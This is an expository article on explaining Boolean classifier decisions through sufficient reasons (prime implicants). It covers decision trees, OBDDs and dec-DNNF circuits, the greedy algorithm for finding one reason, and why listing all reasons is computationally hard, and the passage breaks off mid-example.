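# Why listing every sufficient reason for a classifier's decision is computationally hard: decision trees, OBDDs and dec-DNNF circuits

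## Boolean classifiers and three ways to represent them

A classifier is a function that assigns every case to a class. For example, a bank's credit model classifies an application as approved or rejected, and a diagnostic model classifies a disease as present or absent. Some researchers in explainable AI require explanations of these decisions to carry a formal guarantee. Such an explanation is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the same decision whatever the other facts are. If the set is also minimal, so that dropping any fact breaks the guarantee, computer scientists call it a sufficient reason.

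A decision often has several sufficient reasons. *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2022) gives the example of a college admission model that accepts an applicant named Susan. One sufficient reason is that she passed the entrance exam and has a high grade average. Another is that she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. An auditor who sees only the first reason will miss that hometown matters to the model, so the auditor wants every sufficient reason. The time needed to list them depends on the classifier's representation. For decision trees, ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs) and dec-DNNF circuits, a program can find one sufficient reason quickly, but listing all of them is hard.

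### The Boolean vocabulary

A Boolean classifier is a function f that takes n features, each 0 or 1, and returns a decision, also 0 or 1. An instance assigns a value to every feature, so there are 2^n possible instances. Numerical features can be converted to Boolean ones using thresholds, such as "income is above a certain amount".

A small loan rule will serve as the running example. It has four features: x1 stands for sufficient income, x2 for savings, x3 for a guarantor, and x4 for a record without default. The bank approves a loan when x4 holds and, in addition, either x1 holds or both x2 and x3 hold. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rule is

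f = x4 ∧ (x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3)).

It approves 5 of the 16 possible instances and rejects the other 11.

A literal is a feature or its negation. In the loan example, x1 means that the applicant has the income, and ¬x1 means that the applicant lacks it. A term is a conjunction of literals, so it fixes the values of some features. An implicant of f is a term that forces f to be 1, whatever values the other features take. The term x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ x4 is an implicant of the loan rule, since income and a clean record suffice for approval. The literal ¬x2 is unnecessary, because x1 ∧ x4 is already an implicant. A prime implicant is an implicant that stops being one if any literal is removed. The loan rule has two prime implicants, x1 ∧ x4 and x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4.

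For rejections, the same notions apply to the opposite function ¬f, which is 1 exactly where f is 0. Its prime implicants are ¬x4, ¬x1 ∧ ¬x2 and ¬x1 ∧ ¬x3. The last one means that an applicant with neither the income nor a guarantor gets no loan, whatever their savings and credit record.

### Decision trees, OBDDs and dec-DNNF circuits

A decision tree tests one feature at each internal node, sends the instance down the branch for the value it finds, and gives the decision at a leaf. No path tests the same feature twice. One tree for the loan rule starts with savings:

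```
test x2
  x2 = 0: test x1
            x1 = 0: reject
            x1 = 1: test x4
                      x4 = 0: reject
                      x4 = 1: approve
  x2 = 1: test x3
            x3 = 1: test x4
                      x4 = 0: reject
                      x4 = 1: approve
            x3 = 0: test x1
                      x1 = 0: reject
                      x1 = 1: test x4
                                x4 = 0: reject
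                                x4 = 1: approve
```

This tree has 7 tests, 5 rejecting leaves and 3 approving leaves. The block "test x1, then x4" occurs twice, and the test of x4 occurs three times.

An OBDD removes such repetition. It is a decision graph in which several branches may lead to the same node, and all paths test the features in the same fixed order, though a path may skip some. The loan tree already follows the order x2, x3, x1, x4, so merging its identical parts gives an OBDD with 4 tests, one for each feature, and two end nodes, one for each decision.

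The saving is small in this example but can be much larger for other functions, such as parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the n features have the value 1. An OBDD for parity needs one node for the first feature and two for each later feature, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count. This makes 2n − 1 tests. A decision tree for parity must test all n features on every path. If a path left a feature untested, changing that feature would change the parity but not the leaf, so the tree would misclassify one of the two instances. The tree therefore has 2^n leaves and 2^n − 1 tests. For 20 features, the OBDD has 39 tests and the tree has 1,048,575.

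De Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, define dec-DNNF circuits as circuits whose leaves are constants or literals and whose inner nodes are either decision nodes, as in an OBDD, or AND nodes. DNNF stands for "decomposable negation normal form", the wider family to which these circuits belong. The inputs of an AND node must not share any variable. This property, called decomposability, lets a circuit treat independent parts of a rule separately. In the loan rule, the credit record is independent of the rest, so a circuit with one decision node and two AND nodes can represent the whole rule. The top node is an AND node whose inputs are the literal x4 and a decision node on x1. The decision node leads to the constant 1 if the applicant has the income and otherwise to an AND node over x2 and x3.

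*Hard Functions in Knowledge Compilation*, de Colnet's doctoral thesis, relates the three forms through an intermediate class, the free binary decision diagram. This is a decision graph in which no path tests a feature twice, though different paths may test features in different orders. A decision tree is a free diagram in the shape of a tree, an OBDD is a free diagram with one fixed order, and a free diagram is a dec-DNNF circuit without AND nodes. Decision trees and OBDDs are therefore both special cases of dec-DNNF circuits. Neither is a special case of the other, because the branches of a tree may test features in different orders and an OBDD may share nodes. A fast algorithm for dec-DNNF circuits thus also works on trees and OBDDs, and a problem that is hard for either trees or OBDDs is also hard for dec-DNNF circuits.

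### Testing whether a term forces a decision

Computer scientists call these forms tractable because algorithms can answer certain questions about the function in time polynomial in the size of the representation. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) sorts more than a dozen forms by which questions they make easy and how compactly they can express functions. The most important question for explanations is whether a given term forces a given decision. For arbitrary Boolean formulas, no polynomial-time algorithm can answer it unless P = NP, because even the special case of the empty term requires checking whether the formula is true for every instance.

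On a decision tree, the test is a walk from the root. At a feature that the term fixes, the walk follows only the branch with that value; at any other feature, it follows both. The term forces approval exactly when the walk reaches no rejecting leaf, and rejection exactly when it reaches no approving leaf. For the term x1 ∧ x4, the walk through the loan tree reaches all three approving leaves and no rejecting leaf, so the term forces approval. For x4 alone, the walk also reaches a rejecting leaf through x2 = 0 and x1 = 0, so x4 does not force approval. The test is exact because no path tests a feature twice, so every leaf the walk reaches belongs to some instance that agrees with the term.

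The same walk works on an OBDD if the program marks visited nodes so that it explores each shared node only once. In both cases, the time grows linearly with the size of the representation.

Dec-DNNF circuits call for a sweep from the leaves upwards. To test for a rejection, fix the term's values and work out for each node whether it can still output 1:

- A constant can output 1 if it is 1, and a literal can unless the term contradicts it.
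- A decision node can output 1 if at least one branch that the term leaves open leads to a node that can.
- An AND node can output 1 if all its inputs can.

The term forces rejection when the top node cannot output 1. In the loan circuit, ¬x1 ∧ ¬x3 makes the decision node on x1 pass to the AND node over x2 and x3. That AND node cannot output 1 because x3 is 0, so the top node cannot either. The rule for AND nodes depends on decomposability. Because the two inputs share no variables, the program can combine any assignment that makes one output 1 with any that makes the other output 1. If they shared a variable, each might be able to output 1 but never at the same time, as with x and ¬x.

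For an approval, the sweep instead finds which nodes can still output 0. A decision node can if some open branch leads to a node that can, and an AND node can if any of its inputs can. The term forces approval when the top node cannot output 0. Decision nodes make this check easy. A general DNNF circuit may contain unrestricted OR nodes. An OR node outputs 0 only if all its inputs output 0 at the same time, and checking each input separately does not show whether that is possible. Darwiche and Marquis show that no polynomial-time test for implicants exists for general DNNF circuits unless P = NP.

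Other familiar forms also make the test easy for only one of the two decisions. In conjunctive normal form (CNF), an "and" of clauses that are each an "or" of literals, the test is easy for approvals but not for rejections. In disjunctive normal form, an "or" of terms, the reverse is true. A method that explains both approvals and rejections needs both tests to be easy, as they are for trees, OBDDs and dec-DNNF circuits.

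A program can use the same test to check whether a term is a prime implicant. It runs the test once on the whole term, then once for each literal with that literal left out, and the term is a prime implicant if only the first run succeeds. Leaving out one literal at a time is enough, because if a smaller part of the term forced the decision, every larger part containing it would too.

### From learned models to circuits

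Banks and hospitals may use models that come in none of these forms. Researchers then compile the model into a tree, diagram or circuit that makes the same decision on every instance. De Colnet describes compilation as computationally demanding, but done only once, in advance, and worthwhile if many questions follow.

Lagniez and Marquis, in *An Improved Decision-DNNF Compiler*, present D4, a program that turns CNF formulas into dec-DNNF circuits. D4 first sets the variables whose values the formula forces. It then splits the rest of the formula into parts that share no variables and makes them the inputs of an AND node. Within each part, it branches on a variable, which produces a decision node. It also stores the formulas it has already handled so that it can reuse their nodes. The loan rule in CNF is x4 ∧ (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x1 ∨ x3). The formula forces x4 to be true. Branching on x1 then leaves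 no clauses if x1 is true and the separate literals x2 and x3 if it is false, which gives the circuit described above.

Bayesian network classifiers compute the probability of a class from the features and compare it with a threshold, or pick the most probable class. The resulting decision is a function of discrete features. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) compiled two simple types of such networks into ordered decision diagrams to explain their decisions. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) tested a newer compiler on 554 problems with a limit of four hours each. It solved 492, while an earlier compiler that outputs OBDDs solved 166. The newer compiler produces a related type of circuit, in which the inputs of each OR node share no variable. On one problem with 22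 features, the time fell from 24,374 seconds to 30, and the circuit had 2,453 nodes for 4,194,304 possible instances. The newer compiler's running time is still exponential in a width that measures how interconnected the network's variables are.

To represent a neural network as a Boolean classifier, researchers usually use binary inputs and neurons that output only 0 or 1. Each neuron compares the weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, so it computes a Boolean function. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C is at least 0.52. This requires only one of A and B to be 1 when C is 0, but both when C is 1. The paper's method compiles each neuron separately, connects the results according to the network's structure, and compiles the whole into a sentential decision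 diagram, a generalization of the OBDD. A network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in 16-by-16-pixel images with 98.74% accuracy became a diagram of 5,900 nodes. The *BDD4BNN* framework (2021) encodes binarized networks, whose weights are also binary, as binary decision diagrams.

Compiling even a single neuron into an OBDD is NP-hard. The general method that Shi and colleagues use can produce an OBDD with on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes for n inputs. If the weights are integers, the size is at most proportional to n·W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. This bound is useful only when the weights are small, and each extra decimal digit of precision makes them ten times larger. In Shi and colleagues' experiment with single neurons of 256 inputs, accuracy stayed at 98.6% with two digits, but all ten runs with five digits ran out of memory.

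A random forest decides by a majority vote of many decision trees. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, combine the trees into a circuit using a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that here counts votes. For a forest of 100 trees on a speech dataset, this produced a circuit of 6,199 nodes in a fraction of a second. But the circuit lacks the properties that make explanation queries fast. Ji and Darwiche therefore convert such circuits into decision graphs that have these properties, but they know of no useful bound on the running time of this conversion.

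Some functions have no small circuit, so no compiler can produce one. De Colnet proves that certain weighted-threshold functions, the kind that a single neuron computes, require DNNF circuits of exponential size, and therefore also exponentially large dec-DNNF circuits, OBDDs and decision trees. For these functions, a test that takes time linear in the size of the circuit takes time exponential in the number of features.

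## What a sufficient reason is and how to find one

A sufficient reason for a classifier f's decision on an instance is a prime implicant that agrees with the instance. It is a prime implicant of f if f approves the instance, and of ¬f if f rejects it. A term agrees with an instance when every feature in the term has the same value in both. The values come from the instance, so we can write a sufficient reason as a set of features. For example, {x1, x4} stands for the term that fixes x1 and x4 at their values in the instance.

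In the loan example, four digits give an applicant's values for x1 to x4. Applicant 1111 has income, savings, a guarantor and a clean record, and the approval has two sufficient reasons, {x1, x4} and {x2, x3, x4}. Applicant 1101 has no guarantor, which leaves only {x1, x4}. The bank rejects applicant 0101, who has savings and a clean record but no income or guarantor. The only sufficient reason for that rejection is {x1, x3}, which here means ¬x1 ∧ ¬x3.

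Shih and colleagues introduced the notion in 2018 as the "PI-explanation", where PI stands for prime implicant. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) adopted the name "sufficient reason" and proved that every decision has at least one. The proof uses the fact that a Boolean function is equivalent to the disjunction of its prime implicants. An approved instance must therefore agree with at least one prime implicant of f, and a rejected instance with at least one of ¬f. If f gives the same decision on all instances, the only sufficient reason is the empty term.

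Some papers use "sufficient reason" for any part of the instance that forces the decision, even if it contains unnecessary features. By the definition above, the whole instance 1111 is not a sufficient reason, although it forces approval.

### The path through a decision tree

People often explain a tree's decision by listing the tests on the path that the instance follows. These tests force the decision, since every instance with the same test results reaches the same leaf, but some of them may be unnecessary. In the loan tree, the path for applicant 1101 tests all four features, in the order x2, x3, x1, x4, although {x1, x4} suffices. The tree tests savings first, but an applicant with income and a clean record reaches an approving leaf whatever the result.

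*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives an example from a textbook, a tree that predicts whether a user will read an article. If the article is long, the tree predicts "skips". If the article is short, it predicts "reads" for a new thread, and for a follow-up it predicts "reads" only if the user knows the author. The path for a short follow-up by a known author therefore tests length, thread and author. But length and author are sufficient, because the tree predicts "reads" for a short article by a known author in either kind of thread.

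The excess can be arbitrarily large, and a better tree does not always remove it. For example, a rule might flag an application if at least one of n warning signs is present. In any tree for this rule, the path for an application without warning signs must test all n features, because any untested sign could change the answer. An application whose only warning sign is the last one tested on that path goes through the same n tests, but that sign alone is a sufficient reason for flagging it, so the path is n times as long as the reason.

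Izza and colleagues found such redundancy in trees from several learning programs, in trees printed in textbooks and research papers, and in trees with a provably optimal balance of accuracy and size. They warn that in medicine, superfluous conditions may distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

A path can also leave out a sufficient reason. The tree approves applicant 1111 after testing x2, x3 and x4, without testing x1. This path happens to be a sufficient reason, but {x1, x4} is another, and it can't be read from the path. A tree for the same rule that starts with x1 would give {x1, x4} instead of {x2, x3, x4}. The two trees give different paths but have the same sufficient reasons, because sufficient reasons depend only on the function.

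### Smallest sufficient reasons

No feature can be dropped from a sufficient reason, but another sufficient reason may have fewer features. For 1111, {x2, x3, x4} has three features and {x1, x4} has two. The difference can be larger with a longer rule of the same form, x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ … ∧ xn). If all features are 1, one sufficient reason has a single feature and the other has n − 1. In practice the difference may be modest. Shih and colleagues compiled a classifier that infers the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Across all its decisions they counted 506 sufficient reasons, of which 35 had nine features, 308 had ten and one had 13.

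Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, consider the reasons with the fewest features the most informative, and they prove that finding one is hard even for decision trees. Given a tree, an instance and a number k, deciding whether some set of at most k features forces the decision is NP-complete. Their proof uses a reduction from the dominating set problem on graphs.

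In a directed graph, a set D of vertices is dominating if every vertex outside D has an incoming edge from a vertex in D. Deciding whether a graph without directed cycles has a dominating set of at most k vertices is NP-complete. Such a graph can be turned into a decision tree with one feature per vertex, where the vertices are ordered so that every edge runs from an earlier vertex to a later one. The tree tests the vertices from last to first until it finds a 0. If there is none, it approves. If it finds a 0 at vertex v, it tests the vertices that have an edge into v, then approves if any of them is 1 and rejects otherwise. The number of tests in the tree is at most the number of vertices plus the number of edges.

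For the graph with vertices a, b, c, d and edges from a to b, from b to c and from b to d, the tree is:

```
test d
  d = 0: test b
           b = 0: reject
           b = 1: approve
  d = 1: test c
           c = 0: test b
                    b = 0: reject
                    b = 1: approve
           c = 1: test b
                    b = 0: test a
                             a = 0: reject
                             a = 1: approve
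                    b = 1: test a
                             a = 0: reject
                             a = 1: approve
```

The instance to explain has the value 1 everywhere, so the tree approves it. A set D of features forces this approval exactly when D is a dominating set:

- Suppose D is dominating, and fix its features at 1. If the tree finds a 0, it finds it at a vertex v outside D. Some vertex in D has an edge into v, and its value is 1, so the tree approves.
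- Suppose D forces approval, and let v be a vertex outside D. Set v to 0, all later vertices to 1, and all earlier vertices outside D to 0. The tree reaches v, finds the 0 and must still approve, so some vertex with an edge into v has the value 1. That vertex comes earlier than v, so it belongs to D.

In the example, both {a, b} and {a, c, d} are sufficient reasons, and {a, b} is the smallest. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding smallest sufficient reasons would also find smallest dominating sets in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP. The tree can also test the vertices with an edge into v from last to first. Every path then follows the same order, which makes the tree an OBDD, so the hardness extends to OBDDs and dec-DNNF circuits.

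This hardness does not apply to the loan rule because the rule is monotone, meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 never turns an approval into a rejection. Shih and colleagues show that for monotone functions, a program can find the smallest sufficient reasons from an OBDD in linear time. On a tree, a program can handle an approved instance by collecting, for each approving leaf, the features that have the value 1 on the path to it. The smallest collection whose features are all 1 in the instance is a smallest sufficient reason. The three approving leaves of the loan tree yield {x1, x4}, {x2, x3, x4} and {x1, x2, x4}, so the smallest sufficient reason for 1111 is {x1, x4}. The dominating-set tree is not monotone, because it approves when only b and c are 1 but rejects when d is also 1.

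Ranking models by this measure contradicts the usual view that trees are the easiest to explain. For a single neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, Barceló and colleagues give a polynomial-time method. It ranks the features by how strongly their values push the sum towards the decision, then fixes those values in order, strongest first, until they guarantee the decision. For networks with several layers, the problem is complete for a class that complexity theorists believe is strictly larger than NP.

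### Abduction with preset variables

Many papers call a sufficient reason an "abductive explanation". The name comes from logic-based abduction, an older problem in AI whose explanations are much harder to find. In that problem, a Boolean function describes which states of the world are possible. An explanation of an observation, such as a symptom, is a term that is compatible with the function and, together with it, implies the observation. The term may use only variables from a preset list, such as diseases.

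De Colnet and Marquis illustrate this with a function that describes the creatures of Tolkien's Middle-earth. The observation to explain is that a creature serves evil, and an explanation may mention only the creature's physical attributes. One explanation is that the creature has pointy ears and skin unlike a human's, because such creatures exist and all of them are orcs, who serve evil.

The restriction to preset variables makes even the existence of an explanation hard to decide. De Colnet and Marquis prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can take a decision tree or an OBDD and a set Y of its variables and decide whether the function has an implicant that uses only variables from Y. The proof is a reduction from SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a CNF formula true. Let the formula have clauses c1, …, cm, and introduce a new variable for each clause,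 z1, …, zm. Build a tree that works as follows:

- It tests z1. If z1 is 0, it evaluates the clause c1 and returns the result.
- If z1 is 1, it tests z2 and treats the clause c2 in the same way, and so on.
- If all the new variables are 1, it returns 1.

Evaluating a clause takes at most one test per literal, so the tree is small. If the tests for all clauses follow a common variable order, the tree is also an OBDD.

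Let Y be the set of the formula's own variables. A term over Y does not fix z1, …, zm, so the tree may evaluate any clause on an instance that agrees with the term. The term is therefore an implicant only if it makes every clause true, in which case the formula is satisfiable. Conversely, any assignment that satisfies the formula is such an implicant. For (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ q), the term q is an implicant of the tree's function. For p ∧ ¬p, no implicant over Y exists because no value of p makes both clauses true.

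We can turn this into an abduction problem by adding a variable e that is true exactly when the tree returns 1. When e is the observation, a term over Y explains it exactly when the term is an implicant of the tree's function.

For sufficient reasons, the corresponding question takes one test. To find out whether the approval of 1111 has a sufficient reason that leaves out income, we fix the other three features at their values in the instance and test whether they force approval. They do, so such a reason exists. Without the credit record, the features x1, x2 and x3 do not force approval, so every sufficient reason includes the credit record. One test is enough because the instance gives each feature's value. In abduction, the values of the allowed variables are open, and r such variables can be fixed in 2^r ways.

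### The greedy algorithm

One sufficient reason is easy to find. The procedure starts with the set S of all features, whose values in the instance trivially force the decision. It then goes through the features in any order, removing each one from S if the rest of S still forces the decision. After the last feature, S is a sufficient reason.

For the applicant 1111, two different orders give two different reasons:

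| Step | Order x1, x2, x3, x4 | Order x4, x3, x2, x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {x2, x3, x4} forces approval: drop x1 | {x1, x2, x3} does not: keep x4 |
| 2 | {x3, x4} does not: keep x2 | {x1, x2, x4} forces approval: drop x3 |
| 3 | {x2, x4} does not: keep x3 | {x1, x4} forces approval: drop x2 |
| 4 | {x2, x3} does not: keep x4 | {x4} does not: keep x1 |
| Result | {x2, x3, x4} | {x1, x4} |

One pass is enough: the algorithm doesn't need to recheck the features it kept, even though it removed others later. This follows from the property behind the test for prime implicants, that if a set of features forces the decision, so does every set that contains it. Suppose the algorithm kept feature i when it held the set T. Then T without i did not force the decision. The final set S is a subset of T, so S without i is a subset of T without i and cannot force the decision either. Hence no single feature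 can be dropped from S, and as in the test for prime implicants, that makes S minimal.

The algorithm makes exactly one test per feature. On trees, OBDDs and dec-DNNF circuits, each test takes linear time, so the total time is at most proportional to the number of features times the size of the representation. On a tree, the algorithm can save tests by starting from the features on the instance's path instead of the whole instance, but it can then find only reasons that lie within that path. For 1111, it would always return {x2, x3, x4}.

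A popular relaxation of sufficient reasons requires only that a large enough share of the instances that agree with the term get the same decision. The proof fails for this relaxation because fixing more features can lower the share. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give a tree with three features and an instance for which the share is 1 when all three features are fixed, 1/2 when any one or two are fixed, and 5/8 when none are. With a threshold of 5/8, the greedy algorithm would keep all three features, although the empty set meets the threshold. Arenas and colleagues also prove that finding even a minimal explanation of this relaxed kind takes more than polynomial time on decision trees unless P = NP.

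The algorithm can also find exact reasons for classifiers other than trees. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Explanations for d-DNNF Classifiers*, show that it runs in polynomial time on any representation that supports three operations in polynomial time: fixing the values of some features, checking whether the resulting function is ever 1, and checking whether it is always 1. d-DNNF circuits, which include dec-DNNF circuits, support all three. A d-DNNF circuit may have OR nodes that are not decision nodes, provided that no two inputs of an OR node can be 1 at the same time.

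That condition resolves the difficulty with approvals in general DNNF circuits. For each node, a program can compute what share of the instances that agree with the term make the node output 1. A literal's share is 1/2 if the term leaves its feature open, and otherwise 0 or 1. An AND node's share is the product of its inputs' shares, because the inputs have no variable in common. An OR node's share is the sum of its inputs' shares, because the inputs are never 1 together. The term forces approval if the top node's share is 1, and rejection if it is 0.

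Sentential decision diagrams are also d-DNNF circuits. Shi and colleagues compiled their network for handwritten digits into one with 5,900 nodes and 256 features. Finding one sufficient reason thus takes 256 tests, or about 1.5 million node evaluations, for a classifier with 2^256 possible instances.

Huang and colleagues find the greedy method in Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on the theory of learning and in programs from the early 1990s that look for minimal sets of contradictory constraints. But *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of Huang and colleagues' work, reports that previous methods for OBDDs first compiled a second diagram containing all the reasons, which could take exponential time even for a user who wanted only one.

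### Finding a few more reasons

One way to look for further reasons is to change the order in which the algorithm tries to drop features. Every sufficient reason R results from any order that puts the features outside R first. The algorithm drops all of those features, because R alone forces the decision, and then can drop nothing from R. But n features have n! orders, and many lead to the same reason. For 1111, 16 of the 24 orders give {x1, x4}, and the other eight, which try x1 before both x2 and x3, give {x2, x3, x4}. A run that returns a known reason does not show whether others exist.

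A few tests can sometimes settle that. Each test removes one feature from the whole instance and checks whether the remaining features force the decision. If they do not, the removed feature occurs in every sufficient reason, and Darwiche and Hirth call it necessary. The only other instance with the same remaining features is the one with the removed feature flipped, so a feature is necessary exactly when flipping it alone changes the decision. A necessary feature is therefore by itself a contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the decision. If the necessary features together force the decision, they are the only sufficient reason. For 1101, the necessary features are x1 and x4, and they force approval, so no other sufficient reason exists.

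Flipping two necessary features at once can leave the decision unchanged. Darwiche and Hirth give the function (X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z) and the instance in which all three features are 1. Each feature is necessary, but flipping both X and Y keeps the decision positive, although the new instance has a different sufficient reason.

For 1111, only x4 is necessary, and x4 alone does not force approval, so the decision has more than one sufficient reason. The following method uses the known reasons to find another. A new reason cannot contain all of a known one, because the extra features would be unnecessary, so it must omit at least one feature of each known reason. The method therefore picks one feature from each known reason, deletes the picked features from the instance, and tests whether the remaining features force the decision. If they do, the greedy algorithm shrinks them to a sufficient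 reason, which is new because it lacks a feature of each known one. If the test fails for every possible choice, no further reason exists.

Start with the known reason {x1, x4} for the applicant 1111. Deleting x1 leaves {x2, x3, x4}, which forces approval, and the greedy algorithm cannot shrink it. That is the second reason. To look for a third, choose one feature from {x1, x4} and one from {x2, x3, x4}, which gives six combinations:

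- Deleting x1 and x2 leaves {x3, x4}.
- Deleting x1 and x3 leaves {x2, x4}.
- Deleting x1 and x4 leaves {x2, x3}.
- Deleting x4 and x2 leaves {x1, x3}.
- Deleting x4 and x3 leaves {x1, x2}.
- Choosing x4 from both reasons leaves {x1, x2, x3}.

None of the remaining sets forces approval, so the list of two reasons is complete.

With n features and k known reasons, there are at most n choices per reason, so the search takes at most n^k tests, plus at most n more to shrink the result. This is polynomial for any fixed k. A bank can therefore give every applicant up to three reasons, since the search for the third takes at most n² tests.

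The bound becomes useless as k, the number of known reasons, grows, because k is in the exponent. Suppose a classifier has 20 features and each known reason contains ten of them. The search for another reason takes up to 100 tests when two are known, 100,000 when five are known and 10 million when seven are known. Twenty features have only 1,048,576 possible sets, so with seven known reasons it would be quicker to test every set. For larger classifiers, neither approach is feasible.

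De Colnet and Marquis cite a proof that deciding whether a decision has a given number of sufficient reasons is NP-hard when that number is part of the input, even if the function is monotone. The proof concerns monotone functions in general, so it does not by itself establish how hard the problem is when the function is given as a decision tree, an OBDD or a dec-DNNF circuit.

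## How many sufficient reasons one decision can have

No decision of the loan rule has more than three sufficient reasons, and only the rejection of applicant 0000 has that many. The number can grow very fast with more features. No sufficient reason for a decision contains another, and Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that a family of subsets of n elements with this property can be no larger than the number of subsets of size n/2 (rounded down). A decision based on 20 features can therefore have at most 184,756 sufficient reasons.

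A simple rule reaches this limit. Suppose a classifier approves an instance when at least 10 of its 20 features are 1. If all 20 are 1, any ten of them form a sufficient reason, so the decision has 184,756 sufficient reasons. An OBDD for this rule needs only 110 test nodes, because it only has to track the number of ones and zeros so far. A decision tree for the rule needs at least 184,756 approving leaves.

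A decision tree for a monotone rule has at least one distinct approving leaf for each sufficient reason for an approval. If R is such a reason, the tree approves the instance in which only the features in R are 1. The features with the value 1 on that instance's path are enough to guarantee approval, because under a monotone rule, changing a 0 to a 1 never turns an approval into a rejection. These features all belong to R, and no smaller part of R guarantees approval, so they are exactly R. Different reasons therefore lead to different leaves. The same argument works for rejections with 0 and 1 exchanged, so if a small tree has a huge number of reasons for one decision, its rule can't be monotone.

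### One feature from each pair

Suppose a decision tree has 2m features in m pairs, (a1, b1) to (am, bm), and approves m instances. The kth approved instance has 0 for ak and bk and 1 for every other feature. The tree rejects all other instances, including the one in which every feature is 1.

An explanation of that rejection fixes a set S of features at 1. S forces the rejection unless some approved instance also has 1 at every feature in S. The approved instance with zeros at ai and bi does so exactly when S contains neither feature. S must therefore contain at least one feature from every pair, and exactly one if it is minimal. There are two choices for each pair, so the rejection has 2^m sufficient reasons. For m = 2, the tree approves 0011 and 1100, and the four sufficient reasons for rejecting 1111 are {a1, a2}, {a1, b2}, {b1, a2} and {b1, b2}.

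The tree is small because it approves only m instances. It can test the features in the order a1, b1, a2, b2, ... and reject as soon as no approved instance agrees with the values found so far. Every test then lies on the path of some approved instance, and each of these m paths has at most 2m tests, so the tree has at most 2m² tests. For m = 20, that is at most 800 tests for 1,048,576 sufficient reasons. Counting shared tests only once gives m² + 2m − 1, or 439 tests. De Colnet and Marquis use trees of this kind, with arbitrary sets of features in place of the pairs, to prove that listing sufficient reasons is hard.

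Some of these reasons have no features in common, such as the one containing all the a-features and the one containing all the b-features. Each feature occurs in exactly half of the reasons, so an auditor who sees one reason picked at random has a 50% chance of missing any particular feature.

The number of sufficient reasons also varies between decisions of the same tree. Any two approved instances differ in four features, so flipping any single feature of an approved instance leads to a rejection. Every feature is therefore necessary, and the approval's only sufficient reason contains all 40 features.

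### A shallow tree with a different feature at every node

The longest path in the tree for 20 pairs tests all 40 features. A decision can also have many sufficient reasons when every path is short, as *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) shows with a complete tree. Every path in this tree tests d features, and no two nodes test the same feature, so the tree has 2^d − 1 features. Each test in the bottom row leads to approval if its feature is 1 and to rejection if it is 0. If every feature of the instance is 1, the tree approves the instance, and so does each of its subtrees.

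For d = 2, the rule is "if x1 then x3 else x2". The approval of 111 has two sufficient reasons, {x1, x3}, which is the path itself, and {x2, x3}, which guarantees approval on both branches of x1.

The same two options exist at every depth. Write s(d) for the number of sufficient reasons at depth d, and consider the feature at the root:

- If a reason contains the root's feature, the instance can only go to the branch for 1. The rest of the reason must be a sufficient reason for that subtree, which gives s(d − 1) possibilities.
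- If a reason leaves the root's feature out, the instance can go either way. The reason must then combine a sufficient reason for one subtree with a sufficient reason for the other, which gives s(d − 1) × s(d − 1) possibilities.

The two subtrees share no features, so none of these combinations contains an unnecessary feature. Therefore s(d) = s(d − 1) × (1 + s(d − 1)), with s(1) = 1.

| Depth | Features | Sufficient reasons |
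|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 42 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,806 |
| 6 | 63 | 3,263,442 |

Each new level roughly doubles the number of features and squares the number of reasons. A seventh level brings the number of reasons to 10,650,056,950,806, although the tree classifies every instance with seven tests.

De Colnet and Marquis prove a version of this recursion for arbitrary Boolean functions. The simple formula for s(d) no longer holds when the two branches share features, because a combination of two reasons may contain unnecessary features, and a reason for one branch may already force the decision on the other.

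For a complete tree with n features, whose depth is log2(n + 1), Audemard and colleagues give a lower bound of (3/2)^((n+1)/2) sufficient reasons, rounded down. For 63 features the bound is 431,439, about an eighth of the exact number. Their proposition claims this bound for every instance, but it does not hold for all of them. Under the rule "if x1 then x3 else x2", the instance 101 has only one sufficient reason, {x1, x3}, while the bound for three features is 2. Because x2 is 0, changing x1 to 0 would make the rule reject, so every sufficient reason must include x1.

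The proof combines reasons from both subtrees at every node, which works only if both subtrees give the instance the same decision. With three features, this holds for the four instances in which x2 and x3 are equal. Each of these has two sufficient reasons, and the other four instances have one each. At any depth, the bound holds for at least one instance. For example, if the bottom tests approve when their feature is 1, it holds for the instance in which every feature is 1.

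### Smallest reasons can be just as numerous

Keeping only the smallest sufficient reasons shortens the list greatly in the complete tree. A reason that leaves out the feature at the root of a subtree must include a reason for each half below, which usually adds more features than it saves. At depth 6 the reasons have between 6 and 32 features, and only two of the 3,263,442 have six. One consists of the features on the instance's path, and the other replaces the next-to-last of these with the feature tested on its other branch.

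In the tree for m pairs the restriction removes nothing, because every reason has exactly m features. Audemard and colleagues prove the same point with a smaller tree, which has the form of a chain. With five features it looks like this:

```
test x1
  x1 = 0: test y1
            y1 = 0: reject
            y1 = 1: approve
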